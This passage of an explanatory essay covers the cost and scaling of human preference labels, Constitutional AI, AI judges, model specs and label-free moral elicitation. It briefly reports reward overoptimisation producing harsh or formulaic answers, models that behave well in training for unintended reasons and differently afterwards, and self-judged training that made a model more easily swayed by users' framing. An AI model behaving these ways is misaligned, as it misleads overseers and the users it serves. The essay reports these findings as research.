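| October 2026 | *EnGRICH* | 60,000 | Pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques |
| November 2026 | *RightDiff* | About 109,000 | Pairs from four public collections |

The later rows don't show how many labels the largest developers now buy for their own models. Liu and colleagues mention one bigger collection, the 2.4 million unpublished pairs used to train the InternLM2 reward models of 2024, but don't say how many had human labels.

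A large number of labels can also come from very few people. When Bai and colleagues first reviewed their annotators, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data.

### Why developers keep collecting

Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons in three stages. They began with answers from a model that had not been through RLHF, and gathered 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness. Next they showed annotators answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16. That stage added 52,000 comparisons on helpfulness but only 2,000 on harmlessness. Finally, for about five weeks, they gave annotators a newly trained RLHF model roughly once a week and collected 22,000 more comparisons, all on helpfulness.

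Meta collected its labels in 14 weekly batches averaging about 100,000 comparisons each, and trained five successive versions of its chat model along the way. Meta and Anthropic both needed fresh labels because training changes a model's answers, and old labels don't cover the new ones. By that standard, Anthropic's harmlessness labels were out of date by the end of the project, since nearly all of them compared answers from the first model.

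Better models also make the annotators' job harder. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model became less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. They suggest that good answers are harder to tell apart, and that the early data contained too few of them to learn from.

Labels may also have to be replaced when the rules change. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes Google's work on detecting unsafe advertisements, where policies change and new kinds of unsafe content appear. Krause and Chang write that in the worst case the model needs a completely new dataset. The same could happen to ethical feedback for an assistant. If a company decided that its assistant should discuss assisted dying openly, every label that had rewarded a refusal to discuss it would train the assistant to follow the old rule.

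### The cost of a million comparisons

The cost of a round of labelling is

$$\text{cost} = N \times k \times \frac{t}{60} \times w$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $k$ is the number of annotators who judge each one, $t$ is the minutes each judgement takes and $w$ is the hourly rate. The table gives the result for a million comparisons under two sets of assumptions.

| Who judges | Assumed time and rate | One annotator per pair | Five annotators per pair |
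|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary annotators | 3 minutes at $20 an hour | 50,000 hours, $1 million | 250,000 hours, $5 million |
| Experts | 30 minutes at $100 an hour | 500,000 hours, $50 million | 2.5 million hours, $250 million |

Three minutes is enough to read a typical comparison but not to check the facts in it. In Meta's data, a conversation with one answer averaged about 800 tokens and the second answer added about 234, for a total of roughly 775 words, which takes about three minutes to read at an ordinary speed. An annotator who also looked up whether prompt treatment would have saved the widower's wife would need much longer.

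The ordinary rate works out at $1 per label, which is in line with other estimates. Liu and colleagues put their cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, gives a rule of thumb of $2 to $5 for a comparison with three annotators, but provides no evidence for it. The expert rate of $50 per label is more speculative. Neither rate includes the cost of recruiting, training and supervising people.

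A thousand experts working 40 hours a week would need about three months to judge each of a million comparisons once. Hiring more experts would shorten this, if enough qualified people wanted the work.

### What extra annotators add

On a pair that splits people 73 to 27, as in the earlier example of the forged message, a single annotator gives the majority's answer 73% of the time. The majority of a panel of five gives it 87% of the time. There is also a 79% chance that the five disagree, in which case the developer can see that the pair is contested, which is impossible with a single label. Five labels are still too few to measure the split on one pair, because the margin of error is almost 40 percentage points.

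For the same money, the developer could have bought single labels for four million more pairs. That would cover many more situations and may be better for questions with clear answers. For moral questions, the developer also needs to know which answers people dispute.

Developers often pay for evidence of disagreement and then discard it. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) use a dataset called MultiPref, in which two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair of responses. The researchers excluded ties, which made up 26% of the judgements, from both training and testing. Dropping them raises the cost of each remaining label by 36%. Bai and colleagues likewise kept only comparisons in which the annotator expressed more than the weakest preference.

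The handbook's recipe is harsher, discarding any pair on which fewer than 70% of annotators agree. With three annotators, a two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so only unanimous pairs are kept. If people split 73 to 27 on a pair, it would be discarded 59% of the time, after the developer had paid for all three judgements. The remaining data would contain few of the moral questions on which people differ.

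### Why people cannot score every output

A reward model trained on enough human labels can score far more outputs than people could. Each step of reinforcement learning for Meta's largest chat model used 512 outputs and took about 330 seconds. If people scored those outputs at three minutes each, every step would require about 26 hours of work, and about 280 people would have to score continuously to keep up.

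A training run lasted between 200 and 400 steps. Having people score the outputs from 400 steps would cost about $205,000 at the ordinary rate, which Meta could have afforded, and about $10 million at the expert rate. But developers run training many times with different settings, and each run produces new outputs. A reward model can score all of them without people having to be available around the clock.

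### What companies appear to spend

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They compared the total estimated revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the total reported costs of training six leading models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

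The two totals measure different things. The labelling companies' revenues come from all their customers and cover much more than preference labels. The computing total covers only final training runs, so it omits experiments and the cost of building data centres. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out annotators whom developers hire directly. The estimate is good evidence that human data is a major expense, but the ratio could easily be wrong by a large factor.

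Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024. They attribute this mostly to Mercor, which grew quickly from a very small base, and they don't expect such growth to continue. The figure can hardly describe the whole market. Bloomberg reported that Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, and 88-fold growth would mean it had only about $10 million the year before.

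Human data is expensive mainly when it requires expertise or long work. One of Zhu and Kang's two case studies is MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model whose developers spent about $500,000 on computing for reinforcement learning and used about 140,000 training examples. Zhu and Kang assume that each example would cost $100 if a person had produced it, which gives $14 million, or 28 times the computing cost. At $1 each, the price of an ordinary comparison, the same number of examples would cost $140,000, less than a third of the computing cost.

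A million expert comparisons at $50 each would cost $50 million, about 6% of Scale AI's reported 2024 revenue. The industry already spends enough on human data that a leading developer could buy a large set of expert moral judgements if it considered them important. Having five experts judge every pair would cost $250 million, which would be much harder to justify.

### Large workforces and careless labels

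InstructGPT's labels came from about 40 contractors. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September, reported that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations on one project. Contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique a set of answers. Some of this work is ethical feedback, since it trains the model to be less sycophantic.

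The following week, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Some contractors had been fired for using AI to do the work. One told Cox that people used AI "all the time" and that, among thousands of workers, many had been caught. Another, who was fired for it, described turning to AI for "a little boost" and feeling no joy in the work.

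The companies try to prevent this. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors who spoke to Cox, said it bans AI use and removes anyone it catches. Reviewers check for repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions forbid them from using AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable, and from telling contractors what aroused suspicion, in case the contractors learn to hide it.

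Another contractor, who had worked for "various AI companies", admitted sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating outputs too. This is one anonymous person's account, and nobody knows how common such behaviour is.

A simple calculation supports that doubt. Suppose 10% of annotators choose at random on the pair that splits people 73 to 27. The recorded split becomes about 71 to 29. If that 10% instead pick the answer they think is worse, it becomes about 68 to 32. The same answer still wins in both cases, but to be equally sure of the result, the developer would need about 25% more labels in the first case and a little over 50% more in the second.

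Labels copied from an AI model could do more damage because they tend to share the same errors. If many annotators ask the same chatbot which answer the widower should get, they will probably submit the same choice, which would raise the agreement rate and make the labels look better. A developer that wanted human moral judgement would also be paying human wages for a chatbot's opinion.

### Pay and working conditions

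The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the fullest account of these jobs from the workers' side. The advocacy group TechEquity and an affiliate of the union surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The respondents did various kinds of data work, including evaluating search results, so the findings are not specific to preference labels. The organisations also campaign for better conditions, and the respondents may not represent the whole workforce.

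Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to about $22,600 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for this time. For someone on the median wage and hours, eight hours of unpaid waiting a week would reduce the effective wage to less than $12 an hour.

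More than half of the workers who had a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. An annotator with no medical training who has two minutes to decide whether a comforting answer is medically false will often have to guess.

Liu and colleagues give experimental evidence that such conditions matter. They had the same annotators check three similar sets of preference pairs and used each set to improve a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. When they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt needed, it rose by 1.1 points. When they followed a full protocol, which let them use search engines and AI tools but left the final decision to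 them, it rose by 3.2 points. These benchmarks mostly don't test moral judgement, but the same help would let an annotator check the facts behind a moral choice.

Paying workers per task can also reward haste. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality work on a platform where they could pay by the hour. Workers on the other platform, who were paid per task, produced labels much faster and supplied about 80% of the data.

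### Diminishing returns

Cost is arguably not the main limit on human feedback, partly because extra labels bring diminishing returns. This holds for human annotators as well as for the simulated ones that Aouad and colleagues used. Bai and colleagues found that reward-model accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from one million comparisons to two million would then cost ten times as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000, for about the same gain in accuracy.

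Meta's reward models were still improving after more than a million comparisons, and the company concluded that more annotation would help. But much of the remaining room for improvement was on pairs where annotators had little preference. On Meta's safety test, its safety reward model matched 94.3% of the choices that annotators had marked "significantly better", but only 55.3% of those where they had marked the difference as negligible or said they were unsure.

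### Choosing what to label

Developers can also get more from each label by choosing which outputs to compare. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, using a policy of about nine billion parameters. Their system generates 16 answers to a prompt and uses 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, to predict which answer in each possible pair an annotator would choose. An annotator then labels the pair where the predictions differ most. The system updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels.

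With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. In one example, a user asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" would have given the reward model almost no new information, so the system chose a pair of conflicting answers. For the widower, the system would probably compare a blunt answer with a gentle one before comparing two gentle ones.

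Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow, so that a million labels would be as useful as a billion. They extrapolated this thousandfold gain from experiments with at most about 200,000 labels. An important limitation of the tenfold gain is that a larger reward model trained on human feedback, rather than people, supplied the labels. The same model also judged the final policies. The simulation therefore left out the errors people make when they get tired or misread an instruction. The prompts covered subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, and the researchers reported no separate results on safety or moral questions.

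Reducing 200,000 labels to 20,000 saves $180,000 at $1 per label and $9 million at $50 per label. If the method works with real people, it may be most valuable for making slow, expert judgement affordable.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) addresses a similar problem and comes closer to ethical feedback, because one experiment selects from about 160,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. However, GPT-4.1 judged the resulting policies by comparing their outputs, which does not directly test whether they behaved better in moral cases.

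The clearest gain on safety content comes from Krause and Chang. They had a language model sort advertisements into acceptable and unacceptable, then sent experts very similar advertisements that the model had sorted differently. They trained the model on the experts' answers and repeated the process five or six times.

Trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels, a model with 3.25 billion parameters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.36 for agreement with the experts on an easier task and 0.23 on a harder one. Trained instead on expert labels, it reached 0.56 with 450 examples on the easier task and 0.38 with 250 on the harder one. A model about half the size did no better with expert labels than with crowdsourced ones, though it needed far fewer. The 10,000-fold reduction in the article's title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which the article gives no detailed results.

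Expert pay makes the saving in money much smaller than the saving in labels. At the rates assumed earlier, 100,000 ordinary labels would cost $100,000, and 450 examples, each judged by two experts, would cost $45,000. Both figures are probably too high for something as short as an advertisement.

This result also comes from a classifier, which sorts content into categories, rather than a reward model that compares answers. The experts were applying a company policy and agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.8. Krause and Chang say labels need to be at least that consistent to reliably beat crowdsourced ones. Careful selection could therefore work well for teaching a reward model a settled rule, such as a ban on helping with fraud. It is much less likely to work on assisted dying, where experts may disagree as much as everyone else.

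### Stretching human labels with AI

Liu and colleagues used a small amount of human work to improve a large collection of existing labels. Annotators first verified a set of preference pairs. AI models then labelled similar pairs, using the human-verified ones as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the results, found the human judgements it got wrong, and collected more pairs like those. After eight rounds, they used the trained reward models and AI judges to filter tens of millions of other pairs without further human help, and kept 26 million.

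Human verification was cheap. The researchers say that people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, but at their reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week for nine months, the total would be only about 100,000. At $0.10 to $0.70 each, 100,000 pairs would cost between $10,000 and $70,000. Fewer than 20 annotators did the work, including some of the researchers, who were not paid for it.

The small human contribution was essential. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the original data produced almost no improvement. In an early version of the project, reward models trained with AI filtering alone reached an average benchmark score of about 74 after eight rounds, against 83 for the full method with human guidance. Combining almost all the popular public datasets also did slightly worse than using the best one alone.

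The gains on safety content depend on the test. On the harmlessness part of a benchmark called RMB, the main 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.8%, compared with 56.8% for the team's earlier model of the same size. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, it scored 96.7%, slightly below the 96.9% scored by an earlier, larger model from the same team, but this test was already too easy to show much improvement.

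We can't learn much from either result about contested moral questions, because the method tends to remove them. The researchers gave priority to pairs with objective answers and little controversy, and discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't decide, so the widower's two answers might never have made it into the training data. About three-quarters of the pairs were classed as objective, and only 11% of the prompts asked for advice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict guidelines may miss minority preferences.

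Another way to get more training data from existing labels is to generate artificial variations of the labelled pairs. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, start with 1,000 human-labelled pairs and make small changes to a language model's numerical representations of the answers. One of their two datasets is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They report that this produces better reward models than generating new text does, with a fraction of the computation. But each artificial pair is designed to keep the original pair's ranking, so if an annotator preferred a comforting falsehood, the variations will repeat that preference. They also won't add any moral consideration that was missing from the original 1,000 pairs.

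### Learning from ordinary conversations

Users react to an assistant's answers for free. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on these reactions, using a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. An AI model used each user's next message to rate their satisfaction with the previous answer. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. After recovering some less obvious positive reactions and removing the unclear cases, the researchers had about 186,000 examples.

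The resulting reward models did about as well as conventional ones on several benchmarks but worse on the original RewardBench. They also improved when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. This is encouraging for coverage, since a chatbot's users are far more numerous and varied than a team of annotators.

Users' reactions were badly misleading on safety, because users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and the complaint looks like evidence of a bad answer. Peng and colleagues used an AI model to find and correct about 572 such cases, roughly 0.3% of the final data. With these corrections, the smaller reward model preferred a justified refusal in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without them.

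The corrections also made the reward model worse at judging harmless requests that an assistant ought to answer. It preferred the helpful answer 97.0% of the time without the corrections, but only 72.0% with them. A few hundred labels had moved the boundary between answering and refusing a long way, and too far for some harmless requests.

At the expert rate assumed earlier, five experts could have judged all 572 cases for about $143,000, and they could have spent some of their time deciding where that boundary should be. Finding the cases would be harder, because a person or an AI model must first search through tens of thousands of complaints for the ones from users who should have been refused.

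## Replacing human labels with AI judgement and written principles

A developer can afford to have five experts judge 572 difficult refusals, but not to have them judge every output that calls for moral judgement. The obvious way to save money is to have an AI model judge instead. Researchers call the resulting labels or scores AI feedback, and often call training on them RLAIF. An AI judge needs instructions, just as a human annotator does. Anthropic's instructions began as 16 short principles and grew into a long public document about how its assistant should behave.

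### Constitutional AI, step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels about harm. They called their 16 principles a constitution and used them in two of the method's three stages.

In the first stage, a model corrects itself. The researchers started with an assistant trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless, and gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. When one prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the assistant recommended an app. The researchers told it to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it replied that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy. They then told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. They repeated the critique and revision four times for each prompt, choosing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned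 a pretrained model on the revised answers along with ordinary helpful ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

In the second stage, an AI model replaces the human annotator. The newly trained model writes two answers to each provoking prompt, and a separate feedback model compares them using a randomly chosen principle. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The feedback model picks A or B, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each letter. The label can therefore be a probability, such as 80% for A, whereas a single annotator's choice records only which answer they preferred.

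The third stage is ordinary RLHF with labels from both AI and people. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40% of the labels. People also wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, and a language model wrote the other 140,335.

In one version, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two answers, which pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% label corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.4, however serious the harm in the worse answer.

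Crowdworkers judged the finished assistant less harmful than one trained on human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison favoured the new method, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over equally harmless ones that dodged the question. The annotators who produced the older harm labels had no such instruction and often rewarded dodging. Better instructions to annotators might have achieved much of the same improvement.

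AI labels didn't prevent overoptimisation either. Policies trained for too long became harsh with users, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers.

### AI labels compared with human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) directly compared training on human labels with training on AI labels, which earlier work had not done. They took pairs of outputs that people had already labelled and had a large Google model, PaLM 2 L, label the same pairs. The model judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because it tended to favour an answer because of its position. The researchers then trained one policy on each set of labels and asked people to evaluate the policies' outputs.

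| Task | Reward model's match with human choices: human labels / AI labels | Human verdict on the policy: human labels / AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% / 74.2% | Preferred to the starting model 73% / 71% of the time |
| Helpful conversation | 76.0% / 67.8% | Preferred to the starting model 64% / 63% of the time |
| Harmless conversation | 72.1% / 69.7% | 76% / 88% of answers judged harmless |

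Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less well than those trained on human labels, but people liked the resulting policies about as much. Part of the improvement on summaries came from longer answers. Correcting for length lowered the win rates to 61% with human labels and 59% with AI labels.

AI feedback's apparent advantage on harmlessness is weak evidence of better moral judgement. Evaluators marked each answer only as harmless or harmful, so an assistant that refused every request could have scored 100%.

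The method also relied on some human labels. The researchers tried several versions of the AI judge's instructions and kept the version whose judgements best matched human choices on a few thousand examples.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They found no measurable benefit from adding AI labels to human ones for summarization.

These models and prices date from 2023, and developers now use AI judgement routinely. Claude 2's reward model and Skywork-Reward-V2 both learned partly from AI labels. Lee and colleagues also tested a version with no reward model, in which an AI judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trained. People preferred this policy's summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same judge's labels.

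### Rubrics and reasoning from a specification

A rubric breaks the judgement into criteria that an AI judge scores one at a time, so the reasons for the total are visible, as they are not with a single rating from 1 to 10. Suppose a rubric for the widower's question gives 3 points for saying nothing false about the ambulance, 1 for acknowledging his grief and 1 for not blaming him. The blunt answer meets only the first criterion and scores 3, while the gentle falsehood meets the other two and scores 2. An answer that is truthful and kind scores 5.

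Unlike a comparison, a rubric can show that both of the original answers are poor. But its author decides the moral question by choosing the weights. If the author adds a point for a warm tone and another for offering further support, the gentle falsehood scores 4 and beats the blunt answer. Requiring every answer to be truthful would prevent this, and would also rule out merciful lies.

Developers can also train a model to reason from written rules. Deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in December 2024, does this without requiring people to label individual answers. The model receives a prompt together with the relevant part of a safety policy and reasons about how the policy applies. A second model, which also has the policy, grades the responses. The developer keeps the good examples, removes the policy from their prompts, and trains the model on them so that it learns to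 recall and apply the policy without being shown it. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a judge with access to the policy provides the reward.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this technique as helpful but incomplete. A model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Preference labels create the same problem because they omit the reasons for each preference, whereas written reasoning at least gives a developer something to inspect.

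### The documents now in use

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023. It drew on an unusual mix of sources, including Apple's terms of service, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic thinks Apple's business terms could be good for humanity*. The company used principles partly to spare people from reading unpleasant material.

The current document, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, describes at length the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic calls it the "final authority" on that vision and says that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, with contributions from several Claude models. When the company announced this version in January 2026, it said that explaining the reasons behind its intentions made the document more likely to cultivate good values.

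OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people. The company's March 2026 account describes a few rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that users or developers can change. A "chain of command" settles conflicts between instructions from different sources. The Spec also includes short examples of answers that follow a rule and answers that break it.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises:

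- Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means working out what people are trying to achieve and helping them do it.
- Minimising harm means staying within fixed safety limits and thinking ahead about what an action could cause.
- Honesty and transparency require the model to be truthful about its knowledge, its actions and its uncertainty.
- Supporting human agency means leaving people better able to understand their situation and make their own decisions.
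- Care means considering the situation of everyone affected, respecting social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. The company is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter as well as what they require. This brings it closer to Anthropic's approach, but the Model Spec still differs from Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's values as rules of action and contrasts them with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

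Both companies still use human feedback, but they disclose little about it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 says that paid workers help through "preference selection". That phrase doesn't show how many labels they supply or whether any concern ethics. OpenAI says the Spec describes the behaviour it wants and deliberately omits the details of training. Other evidence, such as the contractors on Project Lily and the user ratings behind the withdrawn GPT-4o update, shows that people remain involved. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of either assistant's moral behaviour comes from the published principles and how much comes from people's choices.

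### Public input to the principles

Anthropic chose the principles in its first constitution in what it called a "fairly ad hoc" way, and wrote that a larger group of stakeholders should develop future versions. It tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI model and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. A model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of helpfulness and harmlessness.

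The organisers favoured statements that all the main opinion groups supported. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it leaves out the questions that divide people most. A model trained on the result must still respond when someone asks about assisted dying, and its answer will depend on how it interprets principles that everyone could accept.

OpenAI has asked the public to react to its Model Spec, which its staff had already written. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the company ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 users around the time of the February 2025 version. Later that year, in a project it calls collective alignment, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with the Spec and changed some passages where they didn't. Constantin's (2026)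 *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* reports that, with the October 2026 version, the company again asked people where they disagreed.

Written principles make public participation much easier, because a thousand people can review 50 principles far more thoroughly than a million pairs of answers. According to Coyne, though, participants have authority only if they represent the public and the company has agreed to be bound by their decision, so a company that chooses which suggestions to adopt is treating them only as evidence.

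### Moral judgement without labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) use neither human labels nor written principles. They ask whether pretrained models already contain moral judgements that a developer only has to bring out.

Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a model a large set of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and looks for the set of true-or-false labels that fits together best. It starts with a few random labels, then repeatedly proposes a label for another claim and usually keeps the changes that raise this score:

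$$\sum_i \log P(\text{label}_i \mid \text{claim}_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims}) \;-\; \text{penalty for contradictions}$$

The first term is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. The second penalizes contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The developer can then train the model on the resulting labels.

In tests on four open models, ICM's labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model on 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgements. ICM did better than prompting the chat versions of the models, and at least as well as training on human labels. On four parts of the ETHICS benchmark, models trained on human labels did better than ICM's raw labels, but training on ICM's labels closed the gap on most parts. Everyday morality improved most, with Mistral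 7B going from 67% to 96%. On the utilitarian questions, it went only from 49% to 60%.

A third test combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". The pretrained models failed to affirm the right in about 12% of cases, the chat models in about 10% and ICM in 4%. But the correct answer was always to affirm the right, which gave ICM an advantage because it rewards labels that are predictable from one another. Some answers counted as failures may also have described the law in certain countries accurately. All the models did better when the statement said that people *should* have the right.

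The comparison with human labels is also flawed, because the source of the labels wasn't the only difference. According to the paper's description of its baselines, training on human labels started from chat models, while training on ICM's labels started from pretrained ones. Both benchmarks had also been public for years before these models appeared, and some of their questions may have been in the pretraining text.

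Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that models learn everyday morality only from annotators. It fits the finding that Llama and Gemma reward models kept different values after training on the same preference labels. But the benchmarks count an answer as correct when it matches what people said, and ETHICS excludes scenarios on which its annotators disagreed. ICM can evidently recover a moral consensus that is already in the training text. A consistent prejudice would also score well on coherence, and ICM would easily recover it if it were common enough in that text.

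*Consistency Is Not Validity* gives a more direct warning. It took 156 dilemmas from classic literature, such as *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to confirm that no action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical viewpoint. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and was trained with its own verdicts as the reward, without any human labels.

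| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is hedged or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whichever party is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, but its judgement did not become wiser. It wrote "must" and "should" far more often, words that the self-judged contest had rewarded. It also became somewhat easier to sway, accepting users' framing more often. That increase was small, but a check with a larger model not involved in the training confirmed it.

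The model also became a less consistent judge. On a separate set of arguments, it failed to reach a consistent verdict on 47% of pairs after training, up from 34% before, mostly because its choice depended on which argument came first. When a policy serves as its own judge, training can make it worse at detecting its own mistakes. A frozen judge would avoid that problem, but the policy could still learn to exploit the judge's fixed preferences.

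### Whether AI feedback solves the scaling problem

AI feedback removes most of the cost per label. It also covers more situations, because a model can write prompts as well as judge the answers. In *Constitutional AI*, a model wrote most of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The prompts a model writes will still tend to resemble its training text and examples.

AI judgement does much more to increase the number of labels than to widen the range of people they represent. A million labels from one AI judge still reflect only that judge's view. Nearly all the language models compared with YouGov's survey leaned towards secular values, and a judge built from one may well prefer answers that lean the same way. A developer could ask the judge to apply a religious widower's standards, but would still need religious people to check whether it had done so accurately.

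A developer also can't average out the judge's errors by asking it repeatedly. When Lee and colleagues had their judge write 16 explanations for each pair and averaged the verdicts, agreement with human choices fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias" and human feedback as the reverse. This understates human bias, since people share biases such as a preference for answers that agree with them. But the concern about AI bias is right, because a consistent judge working from flawed principles will produce the same flaw in every label.

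AI judges are more competent than human annotators in some ways. A capable model knows more medicine than most annotators and can read a long story without hurrying. If an answer overstated the benefits of an experimental drug, a good AI judge would be more likely to notice than an annotator paid to decide in two minutes. But it would be no better placed than a person to judge the brother's complaint about his sister, because neither has her side of the story.

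Better knowledge of facts also doesn't settle how to weigh them. OpenAI argues that it still needs a Spec because intelligence, which can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values. The judge must get those trade-offs from somewhere else. In *Constitutional AI*, the main feedback model was a pretrained language model, whose values came from the text it was trained on. The version that reasoned before choosing was an assistant already trained on human helpfulness labels. In both cases people shaped the judge's moral outlook without deliberately answering moral questions.

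An AI judge can fill some of Coyne's three roles better than others. It is well suited to extending its designers' judgement, because they can tell it what they think and overrule it when it is wrong. It can supply evidence about facts, and perhaps about what a community believes. It has no authority of its own, because it isn't a member of the public and represents nobody. Any authority its verdicts have must come from the people who chose the principles, and that authority is weaker wherever the principles leave the answer to the judge.

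Developers also need to check the AI judge's labels. If experts reviewed about 1,070 randomly chosen labels at $50 each, a developer could estimate, to within 3 percentage points, how often they agreed with the judge. This would cost about $53,000, compared with $50 million for a million expert labels. But if 1% of the pairs concerned the end of life, the sample would contain only about 11 of them, so the developer would need separate samples for the moral topics that matter most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent work on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones, which would be another use for these samples.

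This kind of checking works only where the experts are better judges than the model. Bai and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in 2022, writing that AI supervision could keep up with more capable models if the supervisor also became more capable and stayed aligned with its designers' goals. They also warned that AI supervision would further automate decisions and quite possibly obscure them.

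OpenAI tests its finished models against the Spec and reports that GPT-4o complied in 72% of test scenarios, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-4o scored lower partly because OpenAI judged an older model by newer rules. The test measures how well a model follows the Spec, and people outside the company have to judge whether the Spec is right.

### Principles that people can read and models have to interpret

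The best argument for written principles is that outsiders can judge them. Bai and colleagues pointed out that even when a company publishes its preference labels, nobody can work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of them. Written principles also make changes visible. By comparing two versions of the Spec, Mowshowitz could see that OpenAI had removed the section on loving humanity and now let users override the rule about controlling the side effects of an agent's actions. He objected to both changes, but he would probably never have known about them if OpenAI had made them by giving annotators new instructions.

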